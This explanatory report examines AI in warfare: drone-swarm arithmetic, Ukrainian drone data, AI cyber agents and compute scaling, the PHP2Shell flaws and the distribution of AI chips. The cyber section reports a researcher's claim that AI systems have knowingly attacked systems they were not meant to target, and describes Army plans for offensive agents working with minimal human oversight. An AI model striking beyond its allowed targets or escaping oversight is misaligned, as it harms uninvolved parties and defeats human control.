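Burdette and colleagues use the law to argue for quantity. In their example, reported by ScienceBlog, one air force has 950 simple autonomous fighters and the other has 300 that are each nine times as effective.

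300 excellent fighters: 9 × 300² = 810,000

950 simpler fighters: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The larger force wins with about 304 aircraft left, which is the square root of the difference, 92,500. The ninefold advantage comes from the Second World War, when Germany's Me 262 jet was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. The RAND analysts suggest this is about the largest advantage in quality that a force could have over a sophisticated opponent.

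The cheaper swarm wins by a thin margin, although ScienceBlog writes that it wins "every time". If the excellent fighters were 11 times as effective instead of nine, they would win with about 89 left. They would also win at nine times the effectiveness if they faced 890 simpler aircraft instead of 950.

The same arithmetic shows that aircraft are far more effective when autonomy lets them all fight at once than when they attack in turns. Suppose the 950 aircraft were remotely piloted and the force had enough pilots and radio channels for only 100 at a time. They would attack in nine waves of 100 and a last wave of 50. Each full wave has a strength of 10,000 and the last has 2,500, so together they would cut the other side's 810,000 by only 92,500. The excellent fighters would win, losing about 18 aircraft.

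### When numbers count for less

Lanchester also described fights in which a force's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by its number, a rule known as the linear law. If soldiers with spears meet in a mountain pass, for example, the extra men at the back can't join in. If gunners fire blindly into a wood, a larger force hidden there offers them more targets, which cancels out the benefit of its extra guns. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) explains that under this law, a small increase in numbers can no longer make up for poor fighting ability.

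The linear law reverses the result in RAND's example. So does an exponent of 1.5, which some analysts use as a compromise for modern battles.

| Exponent on numbers | 300 excellent fighters | 950 simpler fighters | Winner | Simpler fighters needed for a draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (square law) | 810,000 | 902,500 | The 950, with about 304 left | 900 |
| 1.5 | 46,800 | 29,300 | The 300 | about 1,300 |
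| 1 (linear law) | 2,700 | 950 | The 300, with about 194 left | 2,700 |

The larger force wins only if the exponent is above about 1.9, so RAND's result needs something very close to the pure square law.

*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) assigns the square law to direct fire and the linear laws to ancient combat and modern indirect fire. The square law roughly describes a hundred drones that can all see the same column of tanks. If the drones have to search a forest for hidden tanks, the number of tanks they find depends on how many are there, and the linear law fits better.

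Neither law describes missile combat well, because both assume a steady stream of fire, while a missile attack arrives all at once and one side may fire first. If the 300 excellent fighters see their opponents first and each fires six missiles that hit half the time, they destroy up to 900 aircraft before the other side fires. To avoid this, the larger force would need decoys, better sensors or enough distance between its aircraft. Davis therefore uses equations that the US naval officer Wayne Hughes developed for salvos. He also argues that cheap drones force troops to stay spread out until just before an assault.

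The historical evidence for the square law is mixed. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) tests the law on daily figures from two Second World War battles. The law's predictions for German forces at Kursk were worse than using the average. It did much better for US forces on Iwo Jima, and in one scenario it performed about as well as the paper's own model. The better result on Iwo Jima makes sense because the equations assume isolated forces without reinforcements, and the Japanese garrison there was cut off. The law is useful for thinking about how to concentrate a force, but it does not reliably predict who will win a particular battle.

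### Precise mass and affordable mass

For decades, armies had to choose between a few accurate weapons and many inaccurate ones. The political scientist Michael Horowitz uses the term *precise mass* for large numbers of cheap weapons that are also accurate. Davis illustrates this by comparing FPVs with the Javelin, an American anti-tank missile. One Javelin costs more than 130 FPVs. If only one FPV in ten succeeds, 130 of them still score 13 hits, at more than four times the Javelin's range. However, an FPV usually carries a smaller warhead, so 13 hits may destroy far fewer than 13 tanks.

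*Affordable mass* means weapons, including larger machines such as fighters, that are cheap enough for a force to buy in quantity and accept losing. The RAND analysts estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie would. For the price of 300 J-20s, a country could buy 1,410 robotic fighters. If the J-20s were nine times as effective, 1,410 robotic fighters would be plenty under the square law, just enough with an exponent of 1.5, and too few under the linear law. At equal cost, the case for quantity is therefore much less fragile than the 950-aircraft example suggests.

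Part of the saving comes from removing the pilot. A robotic fighter needs no cockpit, ejection seat or life support, so it can be smaller and lighter. Training a fighter pilot takes three to four years and costs about $11 million, according to US government estimates cited by the website Live in the Future. Pilots must also keep practising, and an F-35 costs more than $30,000 an hour to fly, so 150 hours a year costs over $4.5 million. A force could instead store robotic aircraft for years like missiles, test them occasionally, and load new software onto all of them at once.

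The US Air Force has begun to buy such aircraft. According to Live in the Future, it awarded production contracts in June 2026 to General Atomics and Anduril for uncrewed fighters that cost less than $25 million each. An F-35 costs about $80 million, so the $24 billion needed for 300 F-35s would buy 960 of the uncrewed fighters. The cost of training one pilot for each F-35 would buy another 132. CSIS's *Updating Augustine’s Law* presents the programme as a response to the long rise in fighter costs. Its title refers to a half-serious forecast by Norman Augustine, an aerospace executive, that by 2054 the whole US defence budget would buy a single aircraft.

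A robotic fighter may be nearly as good as a crewed one in some respects. In 2024 Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, rode in an F-16 flown by AI against a pilot with two or three thousand hours of experience. He called it "roughly an even fight", as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The Global Race to Produce AI-Driven War Machines*. But the two aircraft were the same type. A cheaper aircraft would probably have a weaker radar and fewer missiles, and better flying might not make up for that.

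The Mitchell Institute (2026), an air-power research group, argues that planners should compare the cost of each effect, not of each aircraft. In the 1991 Gulf War, an attack by four F/A-18s on one target with three aiming points took 41 aircraft in total, including those protecting and supporting the bombers. Twenty stealthy F-117s could attack 28 targets with 38 aiming points. That is about 14 aircraft per aiming point for the F/A-18s and about half an aircraft for the F-117s. This is a strong argument against buying by unit price alone, but a weaker one against aircraft that a force is willing to lose, because many of the 41 were there to bring the bombers and their crews home.

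### Evidence from Ukraine

Ukraine made about two million drones in 2024, and by December 2025 Davis put its annual output at four million. It also makes larger drones for strikes deep inside Russia, about 300 a day in August 2026 with a goal of 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

Ukrainian forces bought 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, only 0.5 per cent of that year's drone production. Bondar estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance (Breaking Defense, 2025). It is unclear whether Ukraine reached that share. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics had reportedly delivered more than 50,000 guidance modules by early 2026, enough for just over 1 per cent of a year's production, though other companies make them too.

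The use of some guided weapons has grown since then. Ukraine fired more than 10,000 Hornets at targets inside Russia in about three months, according to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). The Hornet is a one-way attack drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres and an onboard system that can detect, track and attack targets by itself. The figure counts launches, so it doesn't show how many hit or how often a person chose the target beforehand.

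The most widely quoted hit rates come from Bondar's report, which says that autonomous navigation raises success from between 10 and 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* recounts that an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that manual hit rates under jamming had fallen to 30 to 50 per cent. At Bondar's midpoints, guidance makes a hit five times as likely. If the official's figure is the right baseline, guidance makes a hit only 1.5 to 2.5 times as likely. Crews may also save guided drones for better targets or give them to better pilots, which would make guidance look more effective than it is. A fair test would have the same crews fly with the software switched on and off under the same jamming, and would count every launch.

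Even the lower estimate would justify the module. If a $500 drone hits 40 per cent of the time, each hit costs $1,250. With a $50 module and a 60 per cent hit rate, each hit costs about $920. The module lowers the cost per hit as long as it raises the hit rate by more than a tenth, in this case from 40 to above 44 per cent, so Ukraine has reason to want guidance even if the most impressive claims are false.

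Breaking Defense calculated that a million guided drones would easily increase killing power twelvefold. That estimate seems too high. Two million unguided drones that hit 15 per cent of the time produce 300,000 hits. If guidance raises the rate to 75 per cent for one million of them, the total is 900,000 hits, three times as many. A twelvefold increase would require far more drones as well as guidance.

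Ground robots are at an earlier stage. In October 2026 a regiment of Ukraine's National Guard sent an AI-guided vehicle 19 kilometres on its first autonomous supply run (Militarnyi, *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission*, 2026). The manufacturer Tencore says, citing statistics from combat units, that its autonomy kit has saved more than 30 per cent of ground robots (Militarnyi, *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs*, 2026).

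| Figure | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate rises from 10–20% to 70–80% | Research institute | Pilots, targets and jamming may have differed |
| Manual hit rate of 30–50% under jamming | Unnamed Ukrainian official | One person's estimate from 2024 |
| Up to four times as many successful strikes with the TFL-1 | Manufacturer | The gain depends on how bad the manual rate was |
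| More than 30% of ground robots saved | Manufacturer, citing combat units | The units may have used the kit on easier routes |
| More than 10,000 Hornets fired in three months | Defence source | Launches, not hits |

Full autonomy was still rare when Euromaidan Press interviewed developers for *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. One, who makes drones for Ukraine's National Guard, said both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. Another described what existed as "task-level autonomy", such as automatic tracking and terminal guidance. With terminal guidance, the pilot still picks the target before the software takes over.

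A swarm, in the strict sense, is a group of drones that share information and divide up the work among themselves. Hundreds of drones launched together are not a swarm if each follows its own route. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations. A typical group had three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs, and the largest had eight, far fewer than RAND's 950. The drones decided among themselves when to strike, and a mission that would otherwise have needed nine people needed three. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has warned that Ukraine must master swarms before Russia does and expects much less human involvement by 2027.

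### Defences, range and factories

Large numbers of drones also give defenders a reason to build cheap weapons. Vernon's *Imagining the Drone Air Force* describes small racing-style interceptors that cost no more than a few thousand dollars and ram or explode near attack and reconnaissance drones worth $30,000 to $200,000. A defender could use ten $3,000 interceptors on one $50,000 drone and still spend less than the attacker. This advantage disappears against $500 FPV drones, and defenders are trying shotguns and other methods against those.

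Interceptors can use edge compute too. Varenikova (2026) reported in the New York Times in June that Ukrainian interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes since November on Shahed-type drones, Russia's main long-range attack drones. Russia has launched thousands of these drones in a single month, so the AI-assisted share was still very small. With more autonomy, interceptors could launch automatically as soon as radar detected an attack.

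Finding the drones has also become cheap. According to The Decoder, Ukraine's Zvook system recognises drones by sound from up to 4.8 kilometres away and reports them within 12 seconds. Each station costs about $500, and the network covers roughly 20,000 square kilometres. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes 96 seconds to cover 4.8 kilometres, which leaves a nearby interceptor crew up to 84 seconds to respond.

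Hughes's salvo equations show why both sides want large numbers. In simplified form, the number of drones that get through is the number that arrive on target minus the number the defence can stop. If a defence can stop 80, an attack by 100 gets 20 through and an attack by 200 gets 120 through, so doubling the attack does six times the damage. But if the defence can stop another 20, none of the 100 get through. The advantage depends on which side can add numbers faster, so cheap drones don't give the attacker a permanent one.

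Electronic warfare remains useful because terminal guidance protects only the end of the flight. A jammer can still cut the link before the pilot has found a target, and it can also block the scout drone sent to find one. Davis notes that most drones still send their video to a ground station for analysis, which requires a working link. A drone that depends on its camera is also vulnerable to smoke, netting, fog and painted decoys.

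Distance limits how well Ukraine's experience applies to other wars. Taiwan is about 130 kilometres from mainland China at the narrowest point, several times the range of most tactical drones. A Hornet could fly that far, but a drone with longer range needs more fuel or a larger battery, which leaves less weight for explosives or makes the aircraft bigger and more expensive. Sinking a large warship also takes a much heavier warhead than disabling a lorry.

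Guidance chips are unlikely to give either side in Ukraine a lasting lead, because both can buy them. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* identified 705 AI-relevant parts from Russian drones, most of them ordinary commercial electronics. US companies made 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory. If similar chips make both sides twice as effective, both strengths in Lanchester's formula double, and the side with more drones still wins.

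The need to build autonomous weapons in large numbers supports the strategists who put industry first. The Australian Army Research Centre considers the ability to design, manufacture and adapt drones quickly central to effectiveness in battle. Layton, a fellow at the Griffith Asia Institute, warns that a long war could favour China because American industry could not quickly replace American combat losses. At $50 each, guidance modules for four million drones would cost $200 million, less than the price of three F-35s. The drones themselves would cost about $2 billion and require 16 million motors, four million batteries and explosives.

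## Cyber operations and weapons research

*Cyber operations* spy on, disrupt or protect computer networks. A program that breaks into an enemy's network needs no motors or explosives, and once an army has written it, it can be copied a thousand times in seconds. Cyber operations and the parts of weapons research done on computers should therefore depend more on computing power than most military work does.

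In cyber operations and weapons research, an AI agent can do much of the work without waiting for a lorry or an aircraft, and a computer can often check the result. An agent trying to open a locked file gets an immediate result and can try something else if it fails. Pruet and colleagues believe that, with enough computing power and data, deep learning (the method behind today's AI models) will solve every challenge for which people can measure success. That claim is too broad to treat as proven, but they also note that progress so far has favoured problems with clear right and wrong answers.

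Computing power speeds up weapons research only up to a point. Engineers can simulate how water flows around a new torpedo and reject a bad shape within minutes, but they eventually have to build the torpedo and fire it in the sea.

### What extra compute buys in cyber operations

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how an agent's success at cyber tasks changes with the computing power it can use. To save money, testers usually stop an agent after a modest number of tokens or steps. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI let each attempt use up to 50 million tokens, and its partner, the security company Irregular, allowed up to 1,000 steps. Both used software that condensed an agent's earlier work so the agent could keep track of it.

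Each doubling of the token limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Models released in November 2025 gained more from the extra tokens than older models did.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, an average gain of 5.4 percentage points each time the tokens double. At that rate, an army that used ten times as many tokens per attempt as its rival would have a success rate about 18 percentage points higher. Raising the rate from 30 to 60 per cent would take another 48-fold increase, to 2.4 billion tokens per attempt, if the pattern held that far.

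A lead in compute therefore helps, but attempts are cheap enough for poorer countries to make too. An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60, so ten thousand attempts would cost around $100,000. On the assumptions used earlier, the Omaha data centre could run some 150,000 full-length attempts a day, which is probably far more than the number of networks any military has to target.

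How many tokens an attacker should use per attempt depends on how selective it is about targets. Irregular suggests measuring the *cost per success*, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If cost rises in proportion to tokens, a 2-million-token attempt in AISI's example costs 40 cents and each success costs $8, while with 50 million tokens per attempt, each success costs $33. As with staff tasks, short attempts are better value for a criminal willing to break into any company, but an army that needs to enter a particular air-defence network may have to pay for long ones.

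A later article, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, relates the number of tokens an agent needs for a task to the time a skilled person would need for it. It compares the successful attempts that used the fewest tokens on 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks.

| Time a skilled person needs | Tokens an agent needs |
|---|---|
| A minute | Thousands |
| An hour | Millions |
| A week | Billions |

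With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80 per cent chance of completing cyber tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million, they had the same chance of completing tasks that take about 14 hours. In one exercise, agents had to work through a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Better models have also raised these figures quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete within a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens had been doubling every 4.7 months. Two models released soon afterwards, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above that trend, and newer ones have since replaced them. Even at the February pace, a model one year newer could handle tasks nearly six times as long, almost as large a gain as twenty times the tokens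 would bring. A country with plenty of chips but an old model might not be able to make up the difference, since AISI finds that older models gain less from extra tokens.

The tests support the idea that compute helps most when an agent can check its own work. Extra tokens raised scores in cyber, programming and mathematics, but not on a set of medical questions, where the agent gets little feedback. War is harder than any of these tests because a puzzle built for a test has a solution, while a real network may have no usable flaw when the army needs one. Its defenders may also notice the intruder and disconnect the machine.

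### The US Army's cyber agents

The US Army wants AI agents that can carry out cyberattacks with little supervision. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents that Army Cyber Command sent to possible contractors about a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. The agents would move through an enemy's network on their own and "neutralize" targets, which could mean temporarily disabling or deleting them. According to the documents, the programme is mainly for offensive missions, which soldiers at keyboards have mostly carried out until now.

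*US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports from public records that companies submitted 65 proposals, and that the Army and a partner organisation chose one on 8 October without naming the winner. According to the partner's website, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". Slides from a June event gave a prototype date of around 23 November, about six months after the start of work. But there was still no contract in late October, and six months from then would be April 2027, so the November date has probably slipped.

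The Army has a practical reason for wanting little oversight. The tool is supposed to work in *air-gapped* networks, which have no connection to the outside world. An agent inside one can't contact an officer for permission, just as a jammed drone can't contact its pilot. It also can't use a distant data centre, so it has to run on the machines it finds there, and an office laptop can't run a leading AI model for 30 million tokens. The Army could use its data centres beforehand to study the likely network and prepare a smaller program, but that program would have to handle on its own anything the planners had missed. In the best-protected networks, a large lead in computing power may therefore be less of an advantage than AISI's results suggest.

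Software that spreads by itself can also reach the wrong machines. In 2017 Russian military hackers released the NotPetya program against Ukraine. It soon spread to companies around the world, including the Russian oil company Rosneft, and did more than $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. NotPetya contained no AI and followed fixed instructions. An AI agent that chooses its own route might avoid hospitals and neutral countries if it can recognise them, but its makers would find it much harder to predict where it would go. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that AI systems had already knowingly attacked systems they weren't meant to target. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover cyber operations, so its two rounds of approval wouldn't apply to such an agent.

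The Army has been more cautious on its own networks. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that a task force of about a dozen people has designed a full defensive team of AI agents, with roles such as network analyst. The agents train in a *sandbox*, a closed copy of a network where they can do no harm. People then check the agents' work on the real network and retrain them before the next task. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said that so far none of the agents had strayed and that the command would reduce the restrictions gradually.

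This gradual approach is possible because the Army owns the network, can see what the agents do and can usually undo their mistakes. The Army has few of these advantages on an enemy's network. It could also rehearse an attack in a sandbox, but the sandbox would be only as accurate as the Army's knowledge of the enemy's network.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Burdette and colleagues argue in their RAND report that AI will help defenders in the long run, because developers can use it to find and remove flaws before they release their software. Developers can read all the code, test it every night, and fix mistakes before an attacker has a copy. Software that people already use is harder to protect.

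The programming language PHP powers up to 70 per cent of the world's websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run programs on somebody else's server. CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug* credits researchers who used an OpenAI model with finding the weakness before hackers could exploit it. But Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that attackers made their first attempts four days before the fixes came out. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says that a developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024, but nobody found a practical way to exploit it at the time.

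| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices the first signs of one flaw |
| 30 July 2026 | The security company Calif begins an audit |
| 11 August | Calif reports a working attack, and OpenAI separately reports the same underlying flaw |
| 17 October | Attackers make their first known attempts |
| 20 October | The flaws' reference numbers leak online |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes |

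Calif needed 12 days to find a working attack, and PHP then needed 71 days to release a fix. The flaws were in parts of the language that handle memory and errors, which nearly every web request uses. A careless fix could have slowed websites or broken third-party add-ons. The maintainers had been debating such drawbacks on and off since 2024, and the Foundation calls the earlier delay a "structural failure". AI helped most with turning a suspected flaw into a working attack, where a computer can check whether an attempt worked, and much less with choosing a fix that would work for millions of websites.

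AI has also given the maintainers more to check. Between 1 July and mid-October, the PHP security team published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, repeated earlier ones or described faults it couldn't reproduce. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, explains that a small group of volunteers and contractors reads each report and tries to reproduce the fault before giving a verdict. The team uses AI to sort the reports, but a person still makes every decision. Attackers have no duty to review everything their agents produce. If only one idea in a hundred works, they can use that one.

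RAND's argument gets some support from the fact that Calif and OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw on the same day. If different searchers tend to find the same flaws, each fix probably removes a weapon from somebody's stockpile. In the short run, though, this overlap is dangerous, because an enemy may well have found a flaw that defenders are still fixing. Amazon saw PHP2Shell attacks before the fixes came out. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, infers that some skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

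The wave of break-ins that many people expected did not come in October. Arghire reported a large amount of hostile activity soon after the fixes appeared, but most of it seems to have failed. In late October the security analyst Adrian Sanabria had seen successful attacks on decoy servers but no evidence of real breaches, and he thought that none of the publicly available attack programs worked. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported much the same. Whittaker credits the maintainers, who secretly got fixes to the biggest web hosts beforehand, and luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. A flaw that was easier to exploit would have tested the defence much better. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

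Many machines will remain exposed for years. Sanabria points out that PHP also runs inside old home routers, storage devices and office equipment, whose owners may not know it is there. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reports that another flaw became public two days after the October fixes and that PHP was still preparing a patch for it on 19 November.

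The length of RAND's "long run" depends mostly on how fast owners repair or replace old systems. Suppose each old system has 100 flaws and AI testing reduces this to 10 in new ones. The table shows the average number of flaws per system at two rates of replacement.

| Years from now | A tenth of old systems replaced each year | Three-tenths replaced each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 63 | 25 |
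| 10 | 41 | 13 |

At the slower rate, the average system still has 41 flaws after ten years, and an attacker may need only one. The figures are invented, but armed forces are probably closer to the slower rate, because their ships and aircraft serve for decades and they have to test software updates carefully before installing them on weapons. Burdette and colleagues are probably right about where software is heading, but an army could still spend ten dangerous years getting there. Using more compute to find flaws would shorten that period only if people also installed the corrections faster.

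### A century of science in a decade

The boldest claim about weapons research is that AI could make today's equipment obsolete long before it wears out. Pruet and colleagues imagine a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. Ten years at that pace would bring a century of progress, so by 2040 a navy could have sensors it would otherwise have expected in 2130.

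The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles and depend on staying hidden. In the paper's example, before the last submarine first deploys, sensing technology would already be fifty years beyond what the Navy would have expected when that submarine retires, which is implied to be around 2080. The example is an illustration, not a forecast.

The argument also holds for speed-ups smaller than tenfold. If research goes *m* times as fast from 2030, the sensors once expected in 2080 arrive 50/*m* years after 2030.

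| Speed of research from 2030 | Arrival of the sensors once expected in 2080 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2080 |
| 2 times | 2055 |
| 2.5 times | 2050 |
| 5 times | 2040 |
| 10 times | 2035 |

Even if research only doubled in speed, the last submarine would spend about 25 years facing technology its designers had not expected until its retirement. The case for worrying about long-lived equipment is therefore stronger than it would be if it depended on a tenfold speedup.

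It is harder to say whether AI can speed up this kind of research at all. Navies find submarines mainly by listening for them. AI is well suited to developing software that picks out a faint engine in a noisy recording, because researchers can test a thousand versions on the same recordings. But the recordings must be made at sea, with a submarine whose position the researchers know. Sound also travels differently through warm and cold layers of water, so a trial that covers every season takes a year, however quickly the team designed the sensor. If such experiments take up 40 per cent of the research time and get no faster, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to a factor of 2.5.

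Faster thinking may also just move the bottleneck to experiments and checking. Suppose a laboratory has twenty ideas a year for better sensors and can test ten. If AI raises the number of ideas to a hundred, the laboratory still tests only ten, and its backlog grows by ninety a year instead of ten. The PHP security team faces a similar limit. It receives far more reports because of AI-assisted research, and a person still has to judge each one.

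A longer backlog can still be useful, because a laboratory that can test only ten ideas a year will do better choosing them from a hundred than from twenty. How much better depends on how well its researchers can identify the promising ideas before a trial.

Simulation can sometimes replace experiments, and the best precedent is probably American nuclear weapons research. After the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, its laboratories came to rely on supercomputers, along with smaller experiments, to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. But the laboratories could check their calculations against records from more than 1,000 earlier explosions, and they were mostly studying designs that had already worked. Researchers developing a new kind of undersea sensor would not have such records to check their simulations against.

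A better sensor also has to be deployed in large numbers. If each sensor can detect a submarine within 10 kilometres, covering the North Atlantic's 41 million or so square kilometres would take about 130,000 of them. Doubling the range would cut the number to about 33,000, because each sensor would cover four times the area. Better research can therefore greatly reduce the manufacturing needed, but 33,000 sensors still require factories, ships to lay them and crews to replace those that fail.

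Submarine designers could also use AI to develop decoys or quieter pumps, and the Navy can replace a boat's electronics during a refit. But it can't easily change the hull or the reactor, so some of the 2080 boat's weaknesses will be set when it is built. Better sensors would endanger a country's ability to retaliate only if they let an attacker find nearly all of its submarines at once.

### When only design gets faster

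Suppose a new missile takes ten years to go from the first drawings to a useful stockpile, and AI makes the design work ten times as fast but changes nothing else.

| Stage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 48 months | 4.8 months |
| Testing | 36 months | 36 months |
| Production | 36 months | 36 months |
| Total | 120 months | 76.8 months |

The tenfold gain in design saves 43.2 months, or 36 per cent of the total. That could matter a great deal in an arms race, but it makes the whole programme only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if design took no time, the missile would still take six years.

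The result depends heavily on how much of the timetable is design.

| Project | Share of time spent on design | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| New software for sonar that a navy already has | 90% | 5.3 times |
| New missile | 40% | 1.6 times |
| Second factory for an existing missile | 10% | 1.1 times |

The shares are only illustrative, but they suggest that AI research will first strengthen a force through new software for weapons it already owns. A navy could install a better sonar program on all its submarines within months, while a better submarine would take years.

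Faster design can also save time by reducing the number of tests. Suppose that the missile goes through three rounds of design and testing because each of the first two tests reveals a fault. Each round would take 16 months of design and 12 of testing, but AI would cut the design time to 1.6 months. If AI also finds one of the faults in simulation, the missile needs one fewer round and the total falls from 76.8 months to 63.2. If the designers hurry and miss a fault that a slower team would have caught, an extra round raises the total to 90.4 months. A programme manager would therefore do well to use some of the extra computing power to look for faults instead of producing more designs.

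Production is the hardest stage to speed up with computation, as the motors and batteries in Ukraine's drones show. AI can help lay out a factory or design a missile with fewer parts, but workers still have to install the machines and suppliers have to deliver the explosives. Once AI has cut the missile's design time to 4.8 months, faster design can save at most another 4.8 months, while a second test range that shortened testing by a quarter would save nine months.

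## Who controls the compute and how it can be denied

A country needs AI chips to run large cyber campaigns or research programmes with AI, and in late 2026 most of the world's AI chips were in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute produced since 2022 is there and about 10 per cent is in China, including chips that China makes itself. The estimate is based on customs records, which cover the market well because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. The US lead was still growing in 2026. In *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), the Taiwanese journalist 何 reports that the United States took 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of the year. China has about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but many are weaker models.

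The Chinese figure is less certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese computing as a lower bound, because outsiders can verify only some of the systems. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), puts China's share of advanced clusters in 2025 at 14 per cent, against about 75 per cent for the United States and less than 5 per cent for the European Union. Even if China had twice as much compute as Epoch estimates, the United States would have more than three times as much as China.

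### Chips and electricity

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Leading chip designer's output in 2026 | Nvidia, equal to 23 million H100s | Huawei, equal to 880,000 H100s |
| Electricity generated in 2023 | 4,300 terawatt-hours | 9,500 terawatt-hours |

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so their total computing power comes to less than 4 per cent of that of Nvidia's chips. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

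The tightest limit on Huawei's production is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Chinese factories make little of it, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory this year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supply in 2028 would raise that only to about 11 per cent, because each Huawei chip would still be far less powerful than an Nvidia chip.

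In November 2026 Epoch AI compared a large Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest by computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Chinese site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, draws 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2's power draw at about 946 megawatts. Horinger has 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity but draws 18 per cent as much power, so Colossus 2 gets about 2.6 times as much computing capacity from each megawatt.

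China could easily supply the electricity needed to match Colossus 2 with chips like Horinger's. It would take about 2,400 megawatts, or 21 terawatt-hours a year, roughly 0.2 per cent of what China generates. But it would also take chips equal to about 1.16 million H100s, more than Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Comparing the two sites exaggerates the national gap, since Colossus 2 is about fourteen times the size of Horinger, while the United States has about seven times China's compute.

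American companies have the chips but are short of electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that China's electricity generation rose from a third of the US level in 2000 to nearly two and a half times it in 2024. In 2024, new US power projects had waited a median of 30 months for approval to join the grid and needed another 35 months to start operating. Many data-centre companies now burn gas on site, but one of the largest turbine makers has sold out through 2028. If those delays got worse, the United States could lose part of its lead even if China made no additional chips.

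### What a military can use

National totals count every chip in the country, but most belong to private companies that use them for non-military work. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The US government can buy time on these chips like any other customer. It can also invoke the Defense Production Act to put its orders ahead of everyone else's, although the dispute with Anthropic suggests that a supplier might fight the terms in court.

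Displacing the other customers would be expensive. Carnegie estimates that a new 100-megawatt data centre earns nearly $200 million a month, so taking over 1,000 megawatts for three months would displace about $6 billion of business. A government could afford that in a major war but would hesitate to spend it on a crisis that might pass.

Secret work also needs guarded buildings, security-cleared staff and networks separate from the public internet, so a commercial data centre with civilian customers can't safely start handling target files at short notice. Troops can use even a secure data centre only while they have a link to it, which is why drones near the front rely on edge compute.

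Pruet and colleagues proposed Compute Mobilization Latency to measure how long a government needs to overcome these obstacles. They warn that a country with a lot of scattered computing power might get little help from it in a crisis if its adversary had already tied computing more closely to its military and intelligence services.

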